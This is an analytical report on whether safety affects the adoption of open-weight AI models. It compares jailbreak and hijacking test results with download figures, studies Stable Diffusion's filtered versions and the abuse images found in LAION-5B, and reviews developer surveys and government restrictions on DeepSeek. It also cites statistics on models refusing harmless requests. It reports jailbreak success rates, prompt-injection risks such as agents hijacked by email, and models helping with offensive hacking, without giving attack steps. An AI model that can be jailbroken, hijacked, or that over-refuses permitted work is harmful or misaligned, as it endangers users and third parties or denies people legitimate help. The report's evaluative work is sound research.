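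The most downloaded Qwen models are also much smaller than the ones testers usually write about. Deniz and colleagues give Qwen3.5 an overall safety, security and privacy score of 76.3 at 27 billion parameters, but only 59.0 at 0.8 billion. A good result for a large Qwen model may therefore be weak evidence about the safety of the tiny one that vLLM loads by default.

DeepSeek's safety also improved. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, jailbreaks succeeded against V3.2 only 9.6% of the time, about as often as against Qwen. But V3.2 had just 648,000 downloads after 90 days, or 0.6 times the benchmark for the largest models. Lambert and Brand later list 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026. Automated downloads may explain the jump, which is a good reason not to base a theory on one model's count. Jailbreaks succeeded 45.3% of the time against V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the same model. Comparing the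 two versions would be useful if someone published matching adoption figures and could account for Speciale's different reasoning ability.

### Kimi and GLM

CAISI has also studied open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss at the same age.

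Safety is unlikely to explain why Kimi K2 Thinking, a capable model, had so few raw downloads. CAISI's published evaluation covered ability and political censorship but not jailbreaking or hijacking, so developers could not have learned from it how vulnerable the model was to either. The censorship was heavy in Chinese but fairly light in English. The model also has about a trillion weights, too many for most people to run, and its downloads were close to the benchmark for very large models.

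Z.ai's GLM-5.2 combined high capability with some good safety results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used the best one for each task, but none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI designed automatically for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

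GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without such a purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese ones. So it protected its users better than it protected other people, which is the kind of safety buyers should want according to the economic theory.

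In Sacra's June figures, Z.ai's models handled about 570 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek's models were used far more even though CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 more vulnerable than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to both hijacking and jailbreaking. But GLM-5.2 had been out for two weeks at most, and CAISI published its results only in July, so the report couldn't have influenced developers' choices in June. Testing whether good publicity about resistance to hijacking attracts users would require tracking GLM-5.2's use after the report.

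Moonshot released a rival, Kimi K3, almost immediately, on 16 July, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a test of developing software attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while GLM-5.2 completed 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

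This willingness may be an advantage for a company that tests its own defences, but it is a danger to the victims of attackers. If developers now move from GLM-5.2 to K3, the reason could be K3's greater ability, its willingness to help, or both. No independent test of K3's resistance to hijacking seems to be available, so the comparison leaves out the safety property that matters most to users themselves.

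### Safety and adoption side by side

| Model | Safety result | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak (CAISI) | 8.8 million downloads by May 2026, sixth among the largest models |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time (*ForesightSafety Bench*) | 0.6 times its size-class benchmark after 90 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks (Deniz and colleagues) | 20.3 times its benchmark after 180 days |
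| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.2 on the same test | 6.7 times its benchmark after 60 days |
| Qwen3-235B (original, with reasoning) | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.5% of the time (*FlagEval Findings Report*) | 4.4 million downloads by May 2026, sixth in its size class |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks (Deniz and colleagues) | 11.9 million downloads by May 2026, third in its size class |
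| MiMo-V2-Flash | No independent result found | 27.2% token share in January 2026, while a free version was available |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No jailbreak or hijacking result from CAISI | 1.3 times its benchmark after 180 days |
| GLM-5.2 | No public hijacking attack succeeded (CAISI) | Z.ai had about 570 billion tokens a day in June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking work (UK AISI and CAISI) | No comparable figure found |

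There is no clear relationship between a model's safety and its adoption. gpt-oss-120b is hard to jailbreak and very popular, Llama 3.3 is easy to jailbreak and fairly popular, and V3.2 resisted jailbreaks well but was adopted slowly at first. The testers used different prompts and attacks, so their percentages can't be combined into a single ranking. Even within one set of tests, a model's rank depends on which kind of safety the reader cares about.

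This table also largely omits obscure models with bad safeguards, since CAISI selects models partly because they are popular or unusually capable. If many models failed to gain users because they were unsafe, the table would not show it.

Popularity can also affect safety. A model maker with millions of users attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from a scandal. Qwen's jailbreak resistance improved after it became widely used. Safety and adoption could therefore be linked in 2026 even if no developer chose a model for its safety.

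### What else could explain the differences

Capability is the most obvious rival explanation. According to CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8% of a set of real programming problems and gpt-oss solved 42.6%. A programmer could prefer V3.1 for that reason, despite its weaker safeguards. But gpt-oss did better on two tests of hacking skill, so which model is more capable depends on the task.

Price also affects adoption, and a free month can hide almost any other influence. Ticong explains that GPT-5-mini cost about 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar results, despite DeepSeek's lower list prices, because V3.1 needed more attempts and more text. By 2026 DeepSeek was cheaper in practice too. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which gives users a good reason to return to DeepSeek whatever they think of its security.

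A model's size limits who can run it. gpt-oss-120b has about half as many weights as Qwen3-235B, so it needs much less memory. Lambert and Brand's measure puts both in the same class, from 100 to 250 billion weights, so it only partly corrects for this advantage. Licences also differ, and Llama's imposes more requirements on developers than gpt-oss's does.

Brand and country are harder to separate from safety, because buyers may judge safety by them. A bank that picks OpenAI's model over DeepSeek's may assume that a well-known American company tests its products more carefully. Some organisations have banned DeepSeek, often because of where data goes rather than how easily the model can be jailbroken. If they then use gpt-oss, adoption of the safer model rises without anyone comparing safety test results.

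Safety properties also tend to be correlated. Among the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better usually refused more harmless requests (the correlation between the two scores was −0.39). If jailbreak resistance gained a model 5% more users and over-refusal lost it 5%, a study that measured only jailbreak resistance could find no effect, even though both properties mattered. Researchers can find models that separate the two, since Qwen3.5 resists nearly every jailbreak but refuses fewer harmless requests than gpt-oss.

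Download counts can also overstate how many people use a model's safeguards. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), copies with their refusals removed circulate widely and mostly derive from families that are already popular, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. A default model can therefore spread without its refusals.

### A study that could separate the causes

Ten models are far too few to separate the effect of safety from the effects of capability, price, size, licence, brand and country. Comparing each model's adoption before and after a safety test result is published would work better, because its size, licence and country rarely change in the same week.

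Usage data already exist to test whether safer open-weight models were adopted more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reconstructs weekly use of every model on OpenRouter from November 2023 to October 2026, using 437 archived copies of the site's rankings and its official data service. It also divides use into twelve kinds of task, of which programming is the largest. Users can easily switch models on OpenRouter, so if they didn't respond to differences in safety, the difficulty of switching would be an unlikely explanation.

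Researchers could compare the change in a model's use after a safety report with the change for similar models that the report didn't mention. They would leave out weeks in which prices changed or a major rival appeared. They could then compare the results across tasks, since hijacking should worry people who run programming agents more than people who write stories.

Suppose that in the month after a report, programming use of the criticised model falls by 12%, while programming use of its rivals falls by 4%. Role-play use falls by 5% for the criticised model and 4% for its rivals. The criticised model has then lost an extra 8 points in programming but only 1 point in role-play. The 7-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the news about hijacking, because general bad publicity should have affected both kinds of use similarly.

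CAISI's published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not include jailbreaking or hijacking results, so they can also be used to check this method. If use fell as much after those reports as after the damaging one in September 2025, users were probably reacting to government attention or to the capability results. If safety results affect adoption, the favourable hijacking result for GLM-5.2 should increase its use by agents. With only a handful of such reports, though, one unexpected release could distort the comparison.

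An experiment would be more convincing. OpenRouter could show hijacking test results beside each model to a random half of its customers. Both groups would otherwise see the same models, prices and brands, so any difference in their choices would come from the safety information. If 2% of customers normally choose a particular model, detecting a rise to 2.2% would take about 80,000 people in each group. Aubakirova and colleagues put OpenRouter's users in the millions, so a sample that large is feasible. However, the experiment would miss companies that run their own derivatives.

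## Stable Diffusion: a filtered successor and a predecessor that stayed in use

Nobody has run such an experiment with language models, but something like it happened with image generators. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering most sexual images out of its training data. The previous version, 1.5, had only light filtering and remained free to download, so users could choose between the two. A year later, researchers reported that the dataset behind version 1.5 contained images of child sexual abuse. The case bears on both selection and displacement, but the filter's effect is hard to isolate because Stability AI changed several other things at the same time.

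### The versions and the filter

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. A research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, the New York company Runway and Stability AI released the first version in August 2022. People could run it on an ordinary gaming computer and train it further. Runway released version 1.5 that October, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. The German nonprofit LAION compiled the list with money from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

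The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 knew that this list included adult material. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* warns that the model is not fit for use in products without extra safeguards.

To filter the training data for 2.0, Stability AI used a LAION program that estimates how likely an image is to be sexually explicit. The model card in Microsoft's catalogue gives the cut-off as 0.1, so the filter removed any image rated at least 10% likely to be explicit. A filter that strict probably also removed many harmless images, such as beach photographs. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The new model was better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. This resembles over-refusal, because a safeguard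 against some uses made many harmless ones worse.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company removed sexual content to protect children. A model that has learned about both children and sexual content may combine the two, and a developer that releases the weights can't check what people later ask the model for. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," Mostaque wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.)

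Mostaque also told critics that they could put the missing material back by training the model further, since adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. But users who wanted an unfiltered model could keep using 1.5 instead, so Stability AI's filtered model had to compete with its predecessor.

### What users objected to

Some users accused Stability AI of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things. Some of the milder comments on Reddit called Stable Diffusion 2 "a step back" and "a regression", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*.

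But according to The Algorithmic Bridge, people were angriest about losing the styles of famous artists. Users had discovered that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" (a game artist) to a prompt produced impressive fantasy scenes. This stopped working in 2.0, mostly for reasons other than the sexual-content filter.

The cause was a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns the words of a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP, and OpenAI had never disclosed the training data. Stability AI replaced it with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data included many artists and celebrities, while LAION's did not. The new encoder had therefore learned little about the name "Greg Rutkowski", even if Rutkowski's pictures were still in the training data.

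People at the time disagreed about whether Stability AI had done this on purpose. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that the company had removed modern artists' names from the labels, probably to avoid lawsuits, but Mostaque denied it. Fortune (2022) presented the trouble with both celebrities and sexual content as Stability AI's response to criticism of earlier versions. Users who read such accounts could easily have blamed "safety" for losses that came from the encoder.

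The encoder also meant that people who had spent months learning to write prompts had to relearn the skill. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* reports that many old tricks no longer worked, while telling the model what to leave out worked very well.

Incompatible add-ons were a further obstacle to adopting 2.0, but lock-in is a poor explanation for why people turned it down in its first weeks. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that teaches an image model a particular style, character or person, and it works only with the kind of base model its maker used. Adapters for 1.5 therefore didn't work with 2.0. But 1.5 was only about a month old, and although users had some habits built around it, very few adapters existed yet. The Civitai data in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) begin in late November 2022,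 and Civitai later became the main site for sharing adapters.

### How much was due to the filter?

Version 1.5 had the old encoder and light filtering, while 2.0 had the new encoder and strict filtering, so a preference for 1.5 could reflect either change. The ideal comparison would be between two models with the same encoder, one with the filter and one without, but nobody released such a pair.

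Version 2.1 comes closest to separating the effect of the filter from that of the new encoder. Stability AI released it on 7 December 2022, about two weeks after 2.0, and said it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive. The cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.98, so an image the program rated 95% likely to be explicit could now stay in the data. Stability AI kept the new encoder. If people had rejected 2.0 only because of its filter, many should have moved to 2.1.

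Most users seem not to have adopted version 2.1. By July 2024, version 1.5 had 11,100 likes on Hugging Face, while Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page had 3,790. Version 1.5 came out less than two months earlier, so its age can't explain a lead of nearly three to one. Likes don't measure use, though, and many users had already gone back to 1.5 by the time 2.1 arrived. The low interest in 2.1 suggests that the encoder or the bad first impression mattered at least as much as the strict filter.

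Two later versions also had filtered training data, and users treated them very differently:

| Version | Released | Sexual content in the training data | Other changes | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Light filtering | Further training of an earlier version | Became the default |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Strict filter | New encoder, larger pictures | Protests from users |
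| 2.1 | December 2022 | Much looser filter | More training | About a third as many likes as 1.5 by July 2024 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Filtered, but it is unclear how strictly | Larger model, two encoders | Became a common base alongside 1.5 |
| 3 | June 2024 | Filtered | New licence | Civitai banned it within a week |

SDXL is the best evidence that filtering alone doesn't stop people from adopting a model. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, complained that the filter had made it worse at drawing human bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, but people adopted it anyway. Wagner and Cetinic compared the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with 1.5 and SDXL, not with 2.0 or 2.1. SDXL produced much better pictures than 1.5, and it brought back OpenAI's encoder alongside a larger one. Those advantages were apparently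 enough to make up for the filter, much as gpt-oss-120b became popular despite refusing many harmless requests.

Civitai said it banned Stable Diffusion 3 because of its licence. Maier feared that a future owner of Stability AI could use the licence to demand fees or force people to take down their derivatives. The model also resembled 2.0 in some ways. It drew badly deformed people, and many users blamed the filter, as did Maier. 404 Media could not confirm that the filter was the cause, and Maier had an interest in the question because Civitai's users wanted to make adult content and the company defended their freedom to do so.

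Image ratings on Civitai give a rough indication of how many users wanted sexual content. In January 2023, 41% of the images shared there were above the site's tamest rating, rising to 80% by December 2024. The higher ratings also cover violence and revealing clothing, and automatic classifiers tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are. Still, a large group of Civitai's users had a reason to dislike the filter. They were probably a minority in the months after 2.0 came out, and people who shared their pictures elsewhere may have wanted different things.

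The filter evidently lost 2.0 some goodwill, since Stability AI loosened it within two weeks of the release. This case can't establish how many users 2.0 lost because of the filter, and the number could be fairly small. The quick change to the filter may matter more than the lost users, since download and derivative counts would not record it.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse images, so the researchers didn't have to view any of them. A Canadian child-protection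 centre confirmed matches where it could.

The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, or about one in every 1.8 million entries. The developers of 1.5 had used only parts of LAION-5B, so it isn't clear how many of these images the model was trained on. Removing them would not have been enough to make the model safe, because a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it learns from adult content and from innocent pictures of children. The filter in 2.0 addressed this second problem, which gave people a reason to prefer the later versions even before anyone knew about the abuse images in the dataset.

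LAION took its datasets offline before Thiel's report was published, according to Fortune (2023). The report recommended that models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*. The largest sites took no such step for eight months.

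At the end of that period, Hugging Face had recorded more than 6 million downloads of 1.5 in the previous month, more than for any other image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), by the AI safety experts David Evan Harris and David Willner. Nobody seems to have published monthly figures from before the report, so some users may have left because of it, but not enough to displace 1.5 as the default.

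Many users may have stayed because the harm fell on the children in the pictures, while users saw no difference in the images they made. Many may never have heard about the report. Hardware may also have been a reason, since newer models such as SDXL needed more powerful hardware than many hobbyists had.

By this time there was also a large installed base. Of the 232,164 items on Civitai by January 2025, 94% were adapters, each of which needs a compatible base model. To switch models, a user with twenty favourite adapters for 1.5 would have had to find or train replacements for all of them. Even a clean version of 1.5 would not have solved this, because the old adapters would probably have worked badly with its new weights. This lock-in hardly existed when people chose between 1.5 and 2.0. It developed after they had chosen 1.5 but before they learned what was in its training data.

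The case can't show which of these reasons mattered most. It fits the prediction that users respond weakly to harm that falls on other people, but it also fits the possibility that users cared and found it too much trouble to switch. A survey of 1.5's users in early 2024 could have distinguished these explanations by asking them whether they knew about the report and how hard it would have been to change models.

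### Removal and re-uploading

In the summer of 2024, Harris and Willner asked the companies involved why the model was still available. Hugging Face did not answer directly, but said that it didn't tolerate CSAM and that it encouraged people to use a different version with built-in safeguards. It had also helped fund LAION-5B, which may have made the question awkward.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an Associated Press report. Harris had contacted Runway days earlier, so the pressure probably played a part, but Runway never said so. Hugging Face said the decision wasn't its own.

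Hugging Face had once been readier to step in when the complaint was about intellectual property. After a takedown request accused Runway's page of infringement, a Hugging Face representative publicly flagged the page and said the company might disable it, according to the discussion *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*. As with the stroke dataset on Kaggle, a company with a legal claim got a quicker response than people who had been harmed.

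The day after Runway's removal, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of its dataset. It had deleted 2,236 links, according to 404 Media. This helped developers about to train new models, but it did not change existing models.

Other people soon put 1.5 back on Hugging Face. One re-upload was in place by 7 September 2024, nine days after the original disappeared, and its monthly downloads show what became of the model:

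| Month | Page on Hugging Face | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million |
| April 2025 | Re-upload | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | The same re-upload | 2.36 million |

The April figure comes from Hugging Face's page for the re-upload, and the November one from a later copy of that page. Downloads fell by about 37% in the eight months that included the removal, and by another 37% in the seven months after. If the removal had driven many people away for good, the first drop should have been clearly larger than the second. The steady decline looks more like a model slowly going out of date. This is a rough guess based on only three figures. The true decline was also smaller, because other copies of 1.5 must have had downloads too.

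Many of these downloads are probably automated. The same account hosts a version of 1.5 that fills in missing parts of pictures, and that version's monthly downloads fell from 3.31 million to 476,000 between April and November 2025. It is more likely that a few large services changed their code than that hundreds of thousands of people lost interest at once.

Some software kept trying to download Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page after the page was gone. On Hugging Face's forum, the user aki0327 reported an error when trying to get the model for a training tool, and someone replied with the address of an identical copy. The removal had broken the preset in many people's tools. This could have been a good time to move them to a different model, but the easiest fix was to change the address and keep 1.5.

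People also had legitimate reasons to preserve 1.5. The makers of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, kept an archive so that developers could test old models. A copy of their notice on Hugging Face describes 1.5 as "several major generational upgrades behind". The archive helps researchers repeat old experiments, but it is just as useful to someone who wants to misuse the model. The 2.36 million downloads in November 2025 don't show how many people were in either group.

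### Payment companies and a new usage policy

Civitai continued to offer 1.5, along with hundreds of derivatives. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that Civitai didn't know what data the model had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Stanford had published its findings about the data eight months earlier. In April 2024, Civitai had also signed child-safety principles that Thorn helped write. According to Harris and Willner, these call on companies to remove models known to have been trained on CSAM.

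Thorn thinks the companies that host models lack a financial reason to remove them, since their business depends on offering models. Its case study also found that nobody was legally liable for ignoring guidelines like these. Bad publicity can partly make up for this, but it has less effect on the hobbyists who make most of the derivatives. Many of them doubt that AI-generated abuse material does harm, or that removing models would help. Thorn therefore expects that even a carefully filtered 1.5 would have achieved little unless the people who trained it further had been equally careful.

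Civitai's payment processors had more influence. In May 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, which people had been using to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. A site that can't take card payments loses its income at once, so this was a stronger threat than another critical article. The ban covered only one type of derivative and did not apply to version 1.5 itself.

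Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing these models, and other users organised to save copies. More than 5,000 of the models turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Wagner and Cetinic had estimated that about 15% of Civitai's adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. The re-uploads that 404 Media found are about 15% of that number. Users may have saved the most popular models first or posted others elsewhere, but the ban probably made many of these models harder to find, though it did less for the people whose likenesses were re-uploaded.

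Stability AI then tightened its usage policy, which from 31 July 2025 prohibited making sexually explicit content with its models. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its online image generator on 30 July. A hosted service has to respond to a policy like this because Stability AI can see what it offers and could take it to court. Stability AI has no practical way to enforce the policy on someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. It is also doubtful whether the policy covers 1.5, which Runway released under a different licence in 2022.

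Stability AI's Hugging Face pages for the filtered versions, 2.0 and 2.1, have since disappeared as well. The 2.1 page was still up in September 2025, with 4,030 likes. According to lzwjava's *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, an AI-generated web page, Stability AI said it was consolidating its range of models and preparing for EU AI Act requirements due in 2026. Microsoft still listed 2.1 in its catalogue in 2026. On Hugging Face, anyone who wants either the filtered model or its predecessor now has to use copies posted by others.

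## What organisations say they want and what governments require

A company that connects a language model to its customers' records has much more to lose from a flaw in the model than a hobbyist using Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it has more reason to ask how safe the model is. In surveys, companies and developers say they care about security, but they often mean the security of their own data. Most of the governments that restricted DeepSeek in 2025 were also worried mainly about data.

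### What developers and companies say

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. About half therefore used both.

In *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Shrivastava (2026) reports that 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. If around 1,100 people answered, a two-point gap could easily be chance, so cost and privacy are effectively tied. Mozilla adds that buyers prioritise licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), presumably in answer to a different question, since licensing would otherwise outrank cost. Mozilla's summary gives no figure for refusals, jailbreaking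 or hijacking, perhaps because few developers mentioned them or because nobody asked about them.

SlashData also asked what developers found difficult about open models. Common answers were deployment, maintenance and updates, and the cost of infrastructure, while model performance was among the least common. Developers struggling with over-refusal might have counted it as poor performance, so the low ranking of performance is weak evidence that refusals don't bother developers much. Developers who find updates hard may leave a flawed version running, which is a bad sign for displacement.

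A 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, had similar findings on cost. According to Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), two-thirds of the organisations surveyed thought open source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary models, and nearly half called cost savings a major reason for choosing it. Meta commissioned the study and was promoting Llama at the time, and Mozilla campaigns for open source, so neither is a neutral source on why people like open models.

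The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar conclusion from company documents and briefings. It and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) used Chinese models. Their joint report attributes adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best American systems. Three companies are a tiny sample, but they were describing models they had actually used.

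### Whose security?

A company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers sends no data to the developer in China, but an attacker can still hijack an agent running on the model by sending it an email. A closed model might resist the same email better, but the company would have to send its data to an outside firm. Managers who chose either model could truthfully say that they had put security first.

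Survey results often don't distinguish concerns about leaked data from concerns about model behaviour. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that "security and privacy concerns" about AI rose from 17% of respondents in 2024 to 48% in 2026, but we can't tell from the combined figure how much each concern contributed to the increase.

The two concerns can lead to opposite choices. An organisation worried about its data has a reason to run an open-weight model privately, even if the model has weak safeguards, but an organisation worried about hijacking has a reason to avoid a weakly safeguarded model wherever it runs. A rise in "security" concerns could therefore increase the use of easily hijacked models.

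Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It replied to critics that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But the assistant also reads messages from strangers, which could contain instructions meant to hijack it. Airbnb's statement doesn't address this risk, though the company may well have tested for it.

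Control over the model can matter for reasons unrelated to either kind of security. Shrivastava describes how a US export-control order made two closed Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for about 20 days in June 2026. Companies that depended on them could do nothing, whereas a company with downloaded weights could have kept working.

### Why choices can differ from stated priorities

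People can tell a survey that safety matters without having to give anything up for it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment that made people weigh privacy against money. Each participant saw six pairs of imaginary AI subscriptions and chose one plan from each pair, or neither. The plans differed at random in price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

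Because price and privacy varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each privacy feature was worth in dollars. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, so a hypothetical privacy feature that made them 5 points more likely to choose it would be worth about $5 a month. Participants gave price as their primary reason for 38% of choices. They placed the lowest value on the privacy feature that gets the most attention in policy debates.

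These consumers were choosing subscriptions and knew exactly what privacy they were getting. A similar experiment could offer developers pairs of models that differ in running cost and in how often hijacking attacks succeed, but nobody seems to have published one.

Developers may also want a safe model but have no good way to recognise it. Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025* reports what organisations usually check before adopting a new piece of open-source software:

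| Check | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| How active the project's community is | 44% |
| How often new versions come out | 37% |
| What other software it depends on | 36% |
| Ratings and download counts | 36% |
| Automated security tests | 31% |
| Reading the source code | 28% |

For ordinary software, more organisations look at popularity than run security tests, even though mature testing tools exist. Model weights are harder to inspect, so popularity may count for even more when organisations choose a model, which would favour the existing default.

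Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a related pattern among chatbot users. The data came from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Those who cared most about a quality tended to prefer the models that other participants considered good at it. But they showed no such preference for individual responses whose text did better on measures of that quality. Those measures may be poor, so this doesn't prove that people fail to recognise what they want. Still, if buyers judge safety the same way, a developer would gain more from a reputation for safety than from improvements that only a test can detect.

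Spending records don't rely on self-reports, but they miss a lot of use. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending. Among customers that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Both figures are far below the 79% of developers who said they used open models, partly because that survey covered only developers already building with AI. Ramp's figures also wouldn't include a company that runs free weights on its own computers.

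### The 2025 restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments can override users' choice of model, and several restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. "DeepSeek" could mean the phone app and website, the hosted service for developers, or the weights. Only the app, website and hosted service sent users' text to DeepSeek's servers in China.

| Government | What it restricted | Whom the rule bound | Main stated ground |
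|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data, and so its app and website | DeepSeek | Privacy |
| Taiwan | Use of DeepSeek's AI service | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Information security, including data sent abroad |
| Australia | DeepSeek products, apps and web services | Federal government bodies | National security |
| South Korea | New downloads of the app, from February to April 2025 | DeepSeek, through the app stores | Privacy |
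| Texas | The app on government devices | State employees | Security against Chinese spying |
| New York | The app on government devices and networks | State employees | Surveillance and censorship |

Australia's wording may have been broad enough to cover the weights on government systems. But none of these rules stopped an ordinary private company from downloading R1 and building a product on it.

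None of them depended on how easily someone could jailbreak or hijack the model, either. New York came closest to objecting to the model's behaviour when it mentioned censorship. In Italy, DeepSeek told the privacy regulator that European law didn't apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea let the app return after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, so DeepSeek could satisfy the regulator there without making the model harder to misuse.

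It is hard to say how these rules affected use of the weights, because Hugging Face's public download counts aren't broken down by country. The available figures give no sign of a large effect. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter peaked in June 2025, several months after most of the restrictions. Chinese models also continued to spread among South Korean developers. That growth was mostly due to Qwen, which the DeepSeek rule didn't mention, and might have been faster without the publicity. A rule against the app could even have increased use of the weights, because running them privately avoided the privacy problem.

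### American proposals to test or restrict Chinese models

By October 2026, the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

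The House committees went further in November, proposing to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). A procurement rule can also affect contractors' non-federal work, because a contractor may find it simpler to drop a model everywhere than to keep it out of federal work alone.

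The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them.

DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A company under investigation may want to look less dependent than it is. If the answer is accurate, though, DoorDash uses Chinese models mainly because it likes them, and could replace most of them fairly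 easily if it had a reason.

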